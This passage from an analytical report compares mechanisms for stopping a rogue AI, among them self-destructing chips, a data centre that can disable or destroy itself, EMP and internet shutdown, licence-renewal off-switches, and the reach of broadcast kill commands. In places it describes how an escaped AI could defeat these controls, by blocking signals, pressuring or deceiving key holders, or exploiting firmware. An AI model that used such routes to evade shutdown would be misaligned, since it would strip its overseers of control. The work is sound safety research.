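IBM received $3.45 million under the programme to develop a glass base for chips that would shatter on a radio signal, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *This Chip Will Self Destruct (If DARPA Can Get It To)*. Xerox's research centre PARC demonstrated a shattering chip in 2015. A laser triggered it, and the glass broke into thousands of pieces along with the circuit on it. The Register (2015) noted that a radio signal could have triggered it just as easily. *Xerox Has Made Disintegrating Computer Chips* (Hackett, 2015) suggested using the technology to destroy cryptographic keys.

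So a small device can destroy itself on an external signal. In the PARC demonstration, though, any sufficiently bright light would apparently have worked, whereas a kill switch would have to verify the command first. Glass that breaks when heated also seems a poor base for an AI accelerator, which can give off hundreds of watts. Breaking one connection in the right place would stop the chip just as well as shattering it, although shattering also keeps an enemy from studying the chip.

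### Wrecking the facility

Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025), in *Guillotine*, propose a data centre with physical fail-safes for dangerous AI models. Guillotine is a hypervisor, a layer of control that confines other software and restricts what it can reach. It has six levels of isolation, and the lowest three leave the computers powered. The other three use physical kill switches:

- **Offline.** The processors lose power, and the network and power cables disconnect in a way that staff can reverse.
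- **Decapitation.** The switch damages the cables, so somebody has to replace them by hand.
- **Immolation.** Fire, flooding, an electromagnetic pulse or some other physical means destroys the processors, the cables, the cooling system and the rest of the infrastructure.

Decapitation is an attractive compromise because it destroys only cheap parts and leaves the processors and data intact for investigators. Restarting the machines then takes physical work, which an AI system cannot do without people or robots.

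The automatic fail-safe, a dead-man switch between the control console and the processors, takes the system offline without destroying anything, so the shutdown can be reversed. For deliberate changes, Mickens and colleagues require at least three of seven administrators to tighten the isolation and at least five to relax it. They chose this rule to favour safety and to protect against a model that had manipulated some of the administrators. But the rule requires only three votes to destroy the building, the same number as to add extra logging, and a later vote of five could not undo the destruction. A higher threshold for the irreversible levels would be an obvious improvement.

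Mickens and colleagues also want inspectors to check in person that the destructive mechanisms work. A data centre permanently equipped to burn or flood itself would endanger its staff even if no emergency ever came. Destroying the data centre makes most sense while it holds the only copy of the model's weights. Once the model has spread, destroying one site leaves copies at the others and also destroys any records there that might have helped people find them.

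### Damaging electronics from outside

The most detailed assessment of what could be done after a model has spread is *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the US research organisation RAND. It examines options that the United States might be able to carry out alone, at short notice and across the world. The assumed scenario is an AI system that has spread or will soon spread globally and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat.

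One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion creates an electromagnetic pulse that induces a voltage in anything that conducts electricity. At a peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, an antenna one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts, which could permanently damage the small components connected to it. A windowless building with metal walls would weaken the field about tenfold, reducing the 500 volts to about 50. Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded, and many devices also have some protection against static electricity.

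Longer cables pick up more energy, so the pulse could badly damage the power grid while leaving many of the target computers working. Damage to the grid would eventually cut off electricity to the AI system, but also to hospitals, water pumps and homes. Large transformers can take a year or more to replace.

A pulse is strong only over a fairly small area. Vermeer estimates that one detonation would expose about 100,000 square kilometres to more than 75 percent of the peak field, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land, about 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150.

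Vermeer argues that a pulse would be viable only if it were destructive enough, which nobody can know without setting one off, and if enough suitable weapons were available. It would also have to damage the AI system more than people's ability to fight back, and other nuclear powers would have to hold their fire while the United States did something that looked exactly like a first strike. He thinks it extremely unlikely that all these conditions would hold, especially on a global scale. Where the authorities know which sites to hit, he suggests cutting the power to a cluster of data centres or a region instead. Critch's non-nuclear pulse emitters would carry less risk of nuclear retaliation, but shielding would weaken their pulses too.

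### Shutting down the internet or sending another AI

Vermeer also considered shutting down the internet to stop the AI system from copying itself further and coordinating its copies. This would leave the computers and their files intact. One method is to make the large network companies at the core of the internet withdraw the routes that carry its traffic. The US government would need control of nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad.

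Another method is to disable the root servers of the domain name system, which translates names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Nine of the 12 organisations that run these servers have their headquarters in the United States, so Vermeer thinks this might be the easier option. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day. But an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly, since names exist mainly for people's convenience.

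Physically disconnecting the network would be more robust, but it has more than 1,500 active exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Private links and satellites would still carry some of it. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI system, and people would have to remove the surviving copies without using the internet. The shutdown would also close one of the routes by which a kill command could reach those copies.

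Vermeer's last option is to use AI against the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer AI" would spread to infected machines and remove the rogue system from them. A cruder version, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself widely and use up the computing power that the rogue system needed. The hunter/killer AI could use whole data centres, while the rogue system might have to run on whatever computers it could find. But the hunter/killer AI would need enough independence to beat a capable adversary, and Vermeer doubts that people could give it that independence and still control it. He still rates AI tools as relatively more likely to work than the other two options, though he calls them highly speculative.

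Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not work well against an AI system that has spread worldwide, which makes prevention and advance planning more important. He did not assess a kill switch built into computers, and lists "alternative hardware-based options" as a subject for future work. His findings somewhat support the case for a built-in switch, because they show how poor the alternatives are. However, he was looking for something one country could do quickly, and a built-in switch would take years of international preparation.

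### The argument for destroying machines

The argument for a kill switch that destroys computers, instead of only disabling them, is that destruction prevents whoever controls the machines from turning them back on, and that the emergency is serious enough to justify the loss.

A local administrator can usually undo a software shutdown or a power cut, but controlling the machine is not enough to restart it after a hardwired lock. The chip could store the hash of a second secret, a release code, and stay locked until it received that code. To make the lock survive a power cut, the designer could use two fuses, one that blows to lock the chip and another that blows to bypass the first. Someone with a laboratory might still break the lock, but they would probably have to work on each chip separately, and buying or stealing other chips could well be cheaper.

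The release code is a weakness because an AI system might deceive, bribe or threaten the people who hold it. Destroying the computers leaves nobody to pressure. But the key holder could achieve almost the same thing by locking the computers first and destroying every copy of the release code later, after people have had time to find out whether the alarm was genuine. The lock would then be practically permanent, provided they can be sure that no copy remains.

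**Destroying chips also may not stop an AI system permanently.** The system can run on other chips if there are enough of them and a copy of its weights survives. Spare machines that are switched off in a warehouse may never receive the command, and an owner who replaces the damaged processors might unknowingly restore the weights from a backup. A lock does not solve these problems either, but it keeps the machines available for investigators, who could look for records of where the copies went.

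An emergency that justifies stopping the machines does not necessarily justify destroying them. The added safety has to outweigh the additional damage. Destruction is worthwhile only if *q* × *d* × *L* is greater than *R*, where *q* is the probability that the alarm is genuine, *d* is the increase in the chance of success from destroying the machines instead of locking them, *L* is the harm the AI system would otherwise cause, and *R* is the additional damage from destroying them. If the alarm is 90 percent likely to be genuine and destruction raises the chance of success by one percentage point, *L* has to be more than 111 times *R*.

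If a hardwired lock works as well as physical damage, *d* is zero and the size of *L* makes no difference, even though advocates who think human extinction is at stake will say that *L* easily passes this test. *R* could also be far more than the price of new computers. *An open response to Wittkotter and Yampolskiy* lists chip factories among the places whose computers nobody can easily turn off without massive damage. A switch that destroyed those computers would take away the means of replacing the rest. *d* could also be negative if people needed the destroyed machines to fight the surviving copies.

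If a kill switch fires by mistake, the key holder can unlock machines that were locked but cannot restore machines that were destroyed. Even when the machines are only locked, the outage may already have killed people by the time they are released. In a discussion of kill switches for military equipment, Scientific American was more concerned about a switch that activates when it should not than about one that fails when needed. It pointed out that tanks start without a key or code because a crew that loses its key in battle is in more danger than a crew whose tank might be stolen.

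Locking is therefore the better default, and people can still destroy the machines later if they can reach them. The case for immediate destruction is strongest when whoever holds the chips refuses inspection and has the time and equipment to defeat a lock. That might justify a destructive command addressed only to those chips, which would require signed, targeted messages that a simple hash lock cannot provide.

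## Chips that stop unless permission is renewed

A broadcast kill switch fails if the command doesn't arrive. The main alternative is a permission-based off-switch, which stops a chip unless its licence is renewed. The licensor, the body that signs the licences, can therefore stop the chip without having to reach it. Such a chip has a dead-man switch, like the pedal that brakes a train if the driver lets go.

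*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* argues for this arrangement because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips in unknown places, behind shielding and without an internet connection. Under this arrangement, an AI system that controlled a machine's network connection also could not keep the chips running by blocking signals, as it could with a kill command, because the chips would eventually stop without new licences.

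### How a licence keeps a chip running

Each of the design's security blocks, the small circuits spread through the accelerator, works independently:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, and the block refuses to do its part of the chip's work.
2. The block generates a random nonce and passes it out of the chip. The chip's owner would probably forward it to the licensor.
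3. If the licensor approves, it signs a licence for that nonce and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key hardwired into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation the block authorises reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops working until it receives another licence.

The block's part of the work can be as simple as a switch that sends data left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. Without that switch, the data doesn't reach its destination and the chip's results are useless. The design treats everything outside the block as untrusted, including the controller that collects the nonces and hands out the licences. An intruder who took over the controller could prevent renewals but couldn't forge them.

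### Why the design uses thousands of blocks

One successful alteration would unlock a chip that had a single security circuit, but a chip with thousands forces the attacker to repeat the alteration many times without damaging the computing circuits beside them. If each alteration had a 99.9 percent chance of success, an attacker who needed 10,000 of them to work would succeed on about one chip in 22,000. The design is meant to protect against somebody unlocking 10,000 or more chips, so it can tolerate an occasional success in a laboratory.

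Even 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5 percent of an Nvidia H100.

This redundancy has limits. Chipmakers routinely switch off faulty sections of large processors and sell the rest as working, so an attacker might settle for unlocking part of a chip. To prevent this, the blocks would have to control connections that every section needs. Identical blocks also have the same flaws, and a stolen signing key unlocks all of them at once. The paper suggests mixing algorithms and including some blocks that use no cryptography.

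In the version without cryptography, the factory stores 10,000 secret bits in each block and the licensor keeps a copy. Each nonce selects 50 of the bits, which the licence must supply. After five years of roughly monthly licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50. The paper estimates that this would take a year at one guess a second, assuming the attacker works on a single nonce. An attacker who could keep requesting nonces until one selected mostly known bits might need only a few hours, so the block would also have to limit how often it issues a new nonce.

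Adding blocks also raises the chance that at least one will fail. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing per year, about 1 percent of chips with 10,000 blocks would have a failure each year. According to the paper, faulty blocks could stop legitimate work, but chip designers will probably manage this as they do with other circuits.

It admits several other difficulties:

- New hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace the chips already in use.
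- The leading accelerator designers would have to cooperate, and the extra blocks could complicate their layouts.
- Each renewal sends about 10 kilobytes of nonces out of the chip. Data centres that keep their machines off the internet might worry that this channel could leak secrets.
- Outsiders could trust the system only after a detailed investigation of its design, its manufacture and the way the keys got into the chips.

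### Could an old licence work again?

A recorded licence would work again only if a block produced a nonce that the licensor had already approved for that block or any other.

The paper calculates the chance that a new nonce matches an old licence, assuming a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, two licences per block per day, and five years of use. It gives a total of 36 × 10¹² old licences, but those factors multiply to 3.65 × 10¹². With 128-bit nonces, the chance of a match is therefore about 10⁻²⁶, not the 10⁻²⁵ in the paper. The paper's total would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip, the number it uses to estimate the area, so the author may have mixed up the two figures.

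The error makes no practical difference. A block that produced a million nonces a second would take about three trillion years, on average, to produce a match, and the match would extend only that block's allowance. A faulty random number generator is a more realistic danger, because it might repeat itself within days. The paper suggests combining several sources of randomness so that an attacker who biases one of them gains nothing.

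### Firmware licences, operating licences and FlexHEG

Security blocks have to go into new chips, but *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) had earlier proposed a version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update, even to chips already sold. Each licence is a small signed file that identifies one chip and contains the licence's serial number and the number of clock cycles it allows. Clock cycles are the ticks that pace a chip's work. The firmware checks the signature, rejects any serial number it has already used, and then counts down the cycles. The example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about six days at two billion cycles a second.

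Because these licences need no nonce, a regulator can issue several in advance, and the owner can store them for use during an outage. But an owner who hoards them can keep running the chips after the regulator stops issuing more. Petrie suggests asking for proof that the owner has used the old licences before granting new ones.

He estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and that chips with suitable security features, which the H100 appeared to have, could have the system within a year. The system would be vulnerable to physical attacks, though he expected these to be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips. An escaped AI system would find physical attacks harder than a smuggler would, since it would need people or robots to carry them out, but it might be much better at finding mistakes in the firmware.

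Petrie's design built on *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The report proposed "operating licences" that a manufacturer or regulator would renew periodically. A security module on each data-centre AI chip would block the chip if its firmware was out of date or it lacked a required licence. The most immediate purpose was to enforce export controls by making smuggled chips stop working when their licences ran out.

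CNAS points out that leading firms already sell chips with many of the necessary features, but these features don't usually have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimates that the firms would need 18 months to four years to close this gap. Citing the same research, Ansari adds another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Even if the firms had started in January 2024, the system would not have been widespread until between mid-2029 and early 2032.

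Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed a broader scheme, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), in their *Interim Report* of August 2024. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which the AI chip shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which can inspect everything that passes between the chip and the outside world. This processor could enforce detailed rules about what the chip does, whereas a simple off-switch can only allow or refuse all work. If somebody tampers with the enclosure, it erases the secret keys inside. It can optionally blow the chip's fuses as well, but then a false alarm during a repair could destroy a working chip.

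The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the FlexHEG reports. In the third, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) write that the proposal's most distinctive advantages are in international governance, where rival states need evidence about each other's chips. For a last-resort off-switch, the extra flexibility is less useful, and concentrating security in one processor is a drawback. Ansari calls that processor a single point of failure and notes that nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

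### What exists so far

Some chip features are already sold under licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip. Intel On Demand shows that a processor can check a licence before it provides a function, but it wasn't designed to resist a government or an AI system.

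In a small demonstration in November 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, and the security startup Mithril Security used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model, according to CNAS (2024). The demonstration only controlled access to one model, so it doesn't show whether an accelerator could lock itself.

In April 2026, Ansari found that hardware off-switches had no working prototypes, and he gave FlexHEG the same rating. Petrie had hoped to see the firmware version within a year, by spring 2025.

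Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia will require the tool at "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to verify where the chips are. Monitoring would help a licensor decide whose licence to renew, but it doesn't stop a chip. Jacobs's *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* reported when Nvidia launched its fleet-monitoring software that it could not disable GPUs. Sharma's newspaper column *'Kill switch'* adds that there is no widely documented case of a chipmaker admitting that an export violation led it to remotely disable chips it had sold.

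### What happens when part of the system fails

A dead-man switch suits machines that are safe when they stop, such as trains, but not aircraft in flight. Most AI training can pause without hurting anybody, although the delay may be expensive. But people need many other computers to keep running.

| Failure | Broadcast kill switch | Permission-based off-switch |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody cuts or jams the network | Machines keep running, and a kill command may not reach them | Chips stop when their allowances run out |
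| The key holder loses every copy of the key | Machines keep running, and nobody can stop them | Chips stop, and nobody can restart them |
| Somebody steals the key | The thief can stop the machines | The thief can keep chips running |
| The power fails briefly | Machines restart normally | Chips with security blocks need new licences to restart |

Suppose a hospital uses an AI accelerator to read scans, and a storm cuts its internet connection for a week. A broadcast kill switch would not affect the server during the storm, but with one-day licences, the scan reader would stop within a day. If only data-centre AI chips needed licences, most of the hospital's other computers would keep working, since O'Gara and colleagues estimate that high-end chips of this kind made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023.

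A longer licence would keep the hospital's server running through the network outage but not through a power cut, because a security block's allowance returns to zero when the chip restarts. The hospital would need backup batteries for the server, and even then a technician who restarted it during the outage could put it out of service until the connection came back. Storing licences in advance, as in the firmware design, would solve this problem.

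In a war, an enemy could shut down every licensed data centre in the country by cutting the cables or bombing the licensor's offices, without attacking any data centre directly. The same attack on a broadcast system would leave the computers running but might make it impossible to stop an escaped AI.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests sending nonces and licences by satellite in such an emergency, or carrying them on storage devices. A data centre with 100,000 chips and 1,000 blocks per chip would need 100 million licences, whose signatures would take up 6.4 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick. But somebody would have to carry the nonces out and the licences back for every renewal, and a power cut in the meantime would probably make the licences useless. This might be practical once a month, but it would be very hard to do every day in a war zone.

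If the licensor goes bankrupt, its staff leave and its servers go offline, every chip will stop when its last licence runs out, even though the key needed to renew licences still exists. Someone could buy the key and charge whatever they liked for renewals. Governments could require a second licensor with its own key, or a release code that permanently frees the chips if the first licensor closes. However, an AI system could try to obtain that code.

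An important advantage of licences is that faults show up quickly, because every renewal tests the key, the network and the circuit in the chip. A broadcast switch could be broken for years before somebody tried to use it in an emergency. If the organisation behind it went bankrupt, the machines would keep running and their owners might not notice that they had lost their protection.

Slowing an unlicensed chip would be gentler than stopping it. Ansari describes a scheme from RAND in which a GPU falls to 1 percent of its normal performance when its licence expires. The owner of a hospital server could still save its data. But an AI system with a million such chips would still have the computing power of 10,000 at full speed, which could be enough to keep it operating.

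Permission-based off-switches are a reasonable option for AI accelerators in large data centres, whose owners can arrange backup power and several ways to reach the licensor. Requiring licences for all computers would be reckless, because the failure of one licensor could stop hospitals, factories and telephone networks at once.

### How long a licence should last

Longer licences let chips keep working through longer outages, but they also let chips run longer after the licensor refuses to renew them. O'Gara and colleagues list the right size of a licence as an open question. The table compares one-day and thirty-day licences for chips that run continuously at full speed and renew only when their licences run out, with renewal dates spread evenly.

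| | One-day licence | Thirty-day licence |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time a chip runs after renewals end | 1 day | 30 days |
| Average time | 12 hours | 15 days |
| Chips that stop during a three-day outage | All | 10 percent |
| Renewals per chip in five years | 1,825 | 61 |

Chips could keep running through a three-day outage by renewing early. A chip that topped up its thirty-day allowance every day would always have at least 29 days left when an outage began or when the licensor decided to stop it. A refusal to renew affects the chip in the same way as a network failure, so any extra time to survive an outage delays a deliberate shutdown by the same amount.

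*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends licences that last for days, to leave time to restore communications. Existing chips might not support very short licences. Petrie estimates that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits for recording old licences. If each licence used one bit, 100 bits would allow one licence every 18 days for five years.

Licences that count operations or clock cycles also have no fixed end date. A chip that runs at a tenth of its normal speed, or sits idle most of the time, can make a one-day licence last for ten days. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "pause button" based on this kind of budget, which limits how much computing a chip can do but not when it does it. This is a sensible way to prevent a large training run, but it is less suitable for stopping an AI system that could do serious harm with a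 modest amount of computing. A licence with a real expiry date needs a tamper-proof clock, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes a reliable clock among the requirements for its guarantee processor.

If the authorities know where the chips are, they can stop them before the licences run out by cutting the power to the building. Unlike ordinary machines, chips with security blocks would stay locked after the power returned until the licensor approved them. Even with thirty-day licences, the authorities could therefore shut down a known site immediately.

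A designer could also add a broadcast command that sets every allowance to zero. Chips that received it would stop at once, and the others would stop when their licences ran out. This would make long licences less dangerous, but anyone who stole the command's key could stop every chip the broadcast reached. The licensor could then restart them by issuing new licences, provided it still had the key for issuing licences and a working connection to the chips.

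## Getting the command to every machine

An expired licence stops a chip wherever it is, but a kill command does nothing to a machine that has no switch or never receives the signal. The reach of a command is the share of targeted machines that it would in fact stop. A simple model multiplies three shares:

reach = share with the switch × share of those that receive the command × share of those whose circuit works

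### Machines without a switch

Suppose a law requires the switch in every new computer, and owners replace 20 percent of the world's computers each year. After one year, 80 percent of computers still predate the law. After two years, 64 percent do, and after *n* years the share is 0.8 to the power *n*. Suppose also that the command reaches 95 percent of the machines with a switch, and that the switch works in 99 percent of those.

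| Years after the law takes effect | Share with the switch | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 19% |
| 5 | 67% | 63% |
| 10 | 89% | 84% |
| 20 | 99% | 93% |

The figures for reception and working circuits are guesses, because nobody can measure them until such a switch exists.

After ten years, the command would fail on 16 of every 100 computers. About 11 would have no switch, four or five would have one but not receive the signal, and roughly one would receive the signal but not act on it. Older machines without switches are the largest problem at first, but they gradually go out of use. Poor reception and faulty circuits remain, so the command never works on more than 94 percent of computers.

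The model also uses the same replacement rate for all kinds of computer, but industrial controllers can stay in service for decades. If owners replaced only 5 percent of them a year, 60 percent would still have no switch after ten years. Most controllers are far too weak to run a large AI model, though, so missing them may matter less than missing a few powerful servers.

Manufacturers outside the mandate are a more lasting problem. If a tenth of new computers came from countries that refused to require the switch, the command would reach 76 percent of computers after ten years instead of 84 percent, and it would never reach more than 85 percent.

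### Radio, satellite and the internet

A commenter on *Safeguarding Humanity* imagines enough radio transmitters to "blanket the earth", and suggests undersea cables, satellites and improvised networks between machines as other routes. The commenter adds that a machine's antenna would work only if the casing let radio waves through, which rules out many metals, and that some places have no radio coverage.

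| Channel | Coverage | Main gaps | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground radio | A region or country, depending on the transmitters | Metal buildings, basements, remote areas | Transmitter sites, their power supply and their link to the key holder |
| Satellite | Most of the Earth from a few satellites | Most indoor and underground machines | The satellites and the ground stations that control them |
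| Internet | Any connected machine, including those indoors | Isolated networks and machines behind firewalls | Routers, servers and cables, some of which the AI system might control |

A satellite would not need much power to reach a receiver in the open. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, the physicist Sherman Frankel (1990) calculated what it would take to send destruct codes to missiles in space. He found that a 12-watt transmitter in geosynchronous orbit could send about 160 bits a second to a small antenna that receives from all directions. A 256-bit kill code would take less than two seconds at that rate.

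Buildings make this much harder. If a metal-walled building cut the signal's field strength tenfold, as Vermeer estimated for an electromagnetic pulse, the received power would fall a hundredfold and the satellite would need 1,200 watts. Alternatively, the satellite could in principle send the code 100 times more slowly, over 160 seconds, because a receiver tuned to a narrower band picks up less noise. A metal case and surrounding electronics would further weaken the signal reaching the chip.

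Long-wave radio gets into ordinary buildings better than higher-frequency radio does. Some clocks already set themselves indoors from long-wave transmitters hundreds of kilometres away. These time signals typically carry about one bit a second. At that rate a 256-bit code would take over four minutes to send, which is acceptable, but a long hash-based signature would take more than a day. Instead of relying on indoor reception, a data centre could put an antenna on its roof and run a cable to the racks. Inspectors could check this in a few thousand large buildings, but not in every home and office.

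The internet reaches machines behind walls, but it can't send one message to every address at once. The key holder would have to contact machines separately, or the machines would have to collect the command from known servers. Home and office routers usually discard incoming messages that no machine behind them requested, so most computers would have to collect the command. Delivery would then depend on software that the AI system may already control.

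Using several channels helps most when they miss different machines. If radio misses 20 percent of machines and the internet independently misses 25 percent, both miss only 5 percent. But a military network might be inside a shielded building and also have no internet connection. If the internet missed every machine that radio missed, the two together would still reach only 80 percent.

The key holder should also repeat the command for weeks or months, to reach machines that were switched off at first. All these estimates assume that nobody deliberately obstructs the command, but an AI system or people helping it might try to.

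### What the missed machines mean

If the command reached 84 percent of a billion computers, 160 million would keep running. The shutdown would cripple an AI system that needed most of the world's computing power, but one that needed only a few machines could continue if any working copy survived.

Suppose each copy fits on one machine, and each machine has an independent 84 percent chance of stopping. The chance of stopping every copy is 17 percent if there are 10 copies and 3 percent if there are 20. For a 99 percent chance of stopping all 20, each machine would need a 99.95 percent chance of stopping. Even at 94 percent, the model's long-run maximum, the switch would stop all 20 copies less than a third of the time.

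A system that needs several machines at once is more vulnerable. If a copy needed eight particular machines, and each had an independent 16 percent chance of surviving, the chance that all eight survived would be less than one in two million. But machines in the same building often have the same age, manufacturer and reception. If the eight machines always survived or stopped together, the copy would have a 16 percent chance of surviving.

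A count of machines also overstates how much computing power survives. If every manufacturer complies, any machine still without a switch after ten years is more than ten years old and probably slow. If these machines contributed almost no computing power, the command would miss about 6 percent of the total instead of 16 percent. Losing the other 94 percent could slow an AI system enough for people to find its remaining copies.

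But the people looking for those copies would need working computers. The command would disable the newest machines of owners who had followed the law, while old and non-compliant machines kept running. A partial success could therefore weaken the response more than the AI system, unless the key holder could exempt the computers that responders need.

Reach would be higher if the switch covered only AI accelerators, because new chips quickly outnumber old ones if the total is growing fast. Suppose the number of accelerators in use doubles every year, and owners retire 20 percent of the old ones each year. Chips without the switch would make up 40 percent of the total after one year and about 1 percent after five. With the same guesses for reception and working circuits, reach after five years would be 93 percent, compared with 63 percent for all computers. Roof antennas at known data centres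 could raise reception to perhaps 99 percent, and reach to 97 percent.

These higher percentages refer to a much smaller set of machines. The switch would leave ordinary computers running for bystanders, but also for any AI system that can use them. Small AI models already run on laptops. A switch in accelerators is a reasonable defence against a system that needs thousands of them, but it would do little against one that could cause serious harm from ordinary computers.

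### Destroying a rocket by radio

The nearest working example of destruction by radio command is a rocket's flight termination system. If the rocket goes off course, a range safety officer on the ground can send a command that ends the flight. NASA's *Reliability Considerations for Launch Vehicle Command Destruct Systems* describes the space shuttle's system, in which explosive charges would cut open each booster's motor case along 70 percent of its length. Each booster had two antennas, two combined receiver-decoders and two detonators. Frankel notes that a range safety officer remotely destroyed the boosters after the shuttle Challenger exploded.

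The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), known as RCC 319, sets common requirements for US test ranges:

- The system must have a predicted reliability of at least 99.9 percent, with 95 percent statistical confidence.
- No single failure may stop the system from working, or set it off in a way that creates an unacceptable safety risk. Designers normally meet this requirement with duplicate components, which they mount apart and supply with separate power.
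- The signal must be at least 12 decibels stronger than the receiver needs, or about 16 times the power, over 95 percent of the directions around the vehicle.
- The receiver must accept an "arm" command before it will accept a "terminate" command.
- Termination must be irrevocable once it starts.

The reliability figure is a prediction. Proving it by trial alone would take about 3,000 successes in a row, and destroying that many rockets is impractical. The Council instead considers the requirement met if the system complies with the Council's rules for design, component tests and preflight checks.

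Even 99.9 percent reliability would leave a million out of a billion machines running. The radio link is also much easier to maintain with a rocket, because range staff know where the rocket is and have transmitters ready for that flight. The 12-decibel margin would not be enough inside a building that cut the signal's power a hundredfold.

Rocket designers also had to improve the security of their commands. The standard receivers respond to combinations of tones on a radio signal. In 2000, the Range Commanders Council began looking for stronger command links. Its *Enhanced Flight Termination System Study Phase I* (2002) acknowledges "vulnerabilities of the current flight termination systems". The National Security Agency helped develop a security solution, and one of the study's seven technical approaches used encryption. The 2025 standard covers both the tone-based receivers and newer ones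 that process digital messages. The newer receivers may fail on no more than one message in 10,000 under the specified signal conditions. The message format is in a separate document that the Council gives only to people with appropriate credentials.

Older equipment stays in use here too, because RCC 319 doesn't require previously approved systems to meet each new version of the standard unless, for example, the vehicle's design changes or someone discovers a serious hazard. The ranges can make such exceptions because they know which vehicles have which equipment, but nobody has a comparable record of the world's computers.

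Some rockets also have a fail-safe that ends the flight if power or the command signal is lost. The Range Commanders Council may accept the risk of an unnecessary termination if the operator is willing to lose the mission and can show that people on the ground are protected.

### Frankel's proposal for nuclear missiles

Frankel wanted operational nuclear missiles to have a destruct system like the one on test missiles, because he worried that one might be launched by accident or without authority. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union had promised to make every effort to render such a weapon harmless or destroy it. But Frankel found that the US government had deployed no way to do this remotely, and he found no official study of the idea in his searches and interviews.

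His system would work like this:

1. Radar, sensors near the missile silos or satellites detect the launch.
2. A control centre receives the alert, and an official with authority over launches decides whether to abort.
3. The centre sends a destruct code to the missile, usually through a satellite.
4. The missile or its warhead destroys itself, preferably in space.
5. The centre gives the target country the missile's position and path, so that it can confirm the destruction.

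Frankel thought that disarming the warhead would be the cheapest and simplest option, but the target country might not believe it had been disarmed. Visible destruction would give that country a reason not to retaliate. The same argument could apply to a kill switch if rival governments wanted proof that a data centre had stopped, though they could also check in other ways, such as measuring the building's power use or sending inspectors.

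The main objection was that an enemy might obtain the codes and destroy a country's missiles after an authorised launch. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser, who wrote that Strategic Air Command had refused to put destruct systems on operational missiles for this reason. Amida's article is a secondary source, but the Los Angeles Times (1990) also reported longstanding objections from the military services. Senator Sam Nunn wanted the Pentagon to overrule them. Retired submarine commanders told Frankel they also worried about added complexity and unreliability.

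Frankel proposed several safeguards in reply. Each code would be a random 32-bit number that matched a number stored in the missile. If the missile accepted only 100 tries, an enemy would have about one chance in 43 million of guessing correctly. Operators would change the codes periodically and store different codes in different places. They could also split a code so that nobody could use it without combining parts from several centres.

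His most important safeguard was a separate "disable code". Once leaders had irreversibly decided to launch, they could send this code to turn off the destruct mechanism, and nobody could turn it on again remotely. An enemy with a stolen destruct code could then no longer use it against the missiles.

The disable code works well for missiles, because leaders know when they have decided to launch and no longer want to be able to abort. Computers have no equivalent moment, because people would need protection from a stolen kill code and an escaped AI system at the same time. A thief could also use a disable code to remove the switch's protection permanently.

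Separate codes for different missiles are also hard to scale up. Frankel's power calculation assumed a broadcast of 50 codes, each repeated six times within ten minutes. At the same 160 bits a second, sending a billion different 256-bit codes once would take about 51 years. A switch for that many machines would need shared codes or signatures.

Frankel also considered the danger that leaders might launch missiles as a bluff if they knew they could abort them, but he thought the history of nuclear weapons made this unlikely. AI developers could similarly be tempted to release a riskier system because they trusted the kill switch, and a reach of 84 percent would not justify that trust.

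### Testing and drills

A destructive switch can never be fully tested on the machines in service, because the test would destroy them. Rocket engineers have the same problem, so they test everything except the final explosion. Under the Range Commanders Council standard, they normally test the receiver and other electronics within 180 days of a flight. They test the whole system within three days of launch, using simulators in place of the devices that set off the explosives. In the last hour before launch, they send a live radio signal to the vehicle while those devices are in a safe condition.

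Computer manufacturers could follow a similar procedure, destroying sample chips to test the last step. If all 3,000 chips in a sample were destroyed as intended, a manufacturer could claim with 95 percent confidence that this step was at least 99.9 percent reliable. Most kinds of chip are cheap enough to test this way. But laboratory tests on new chips would not show whether the circuit would still work after ten years, or whether the signal would reach machines in ordinary buildings.

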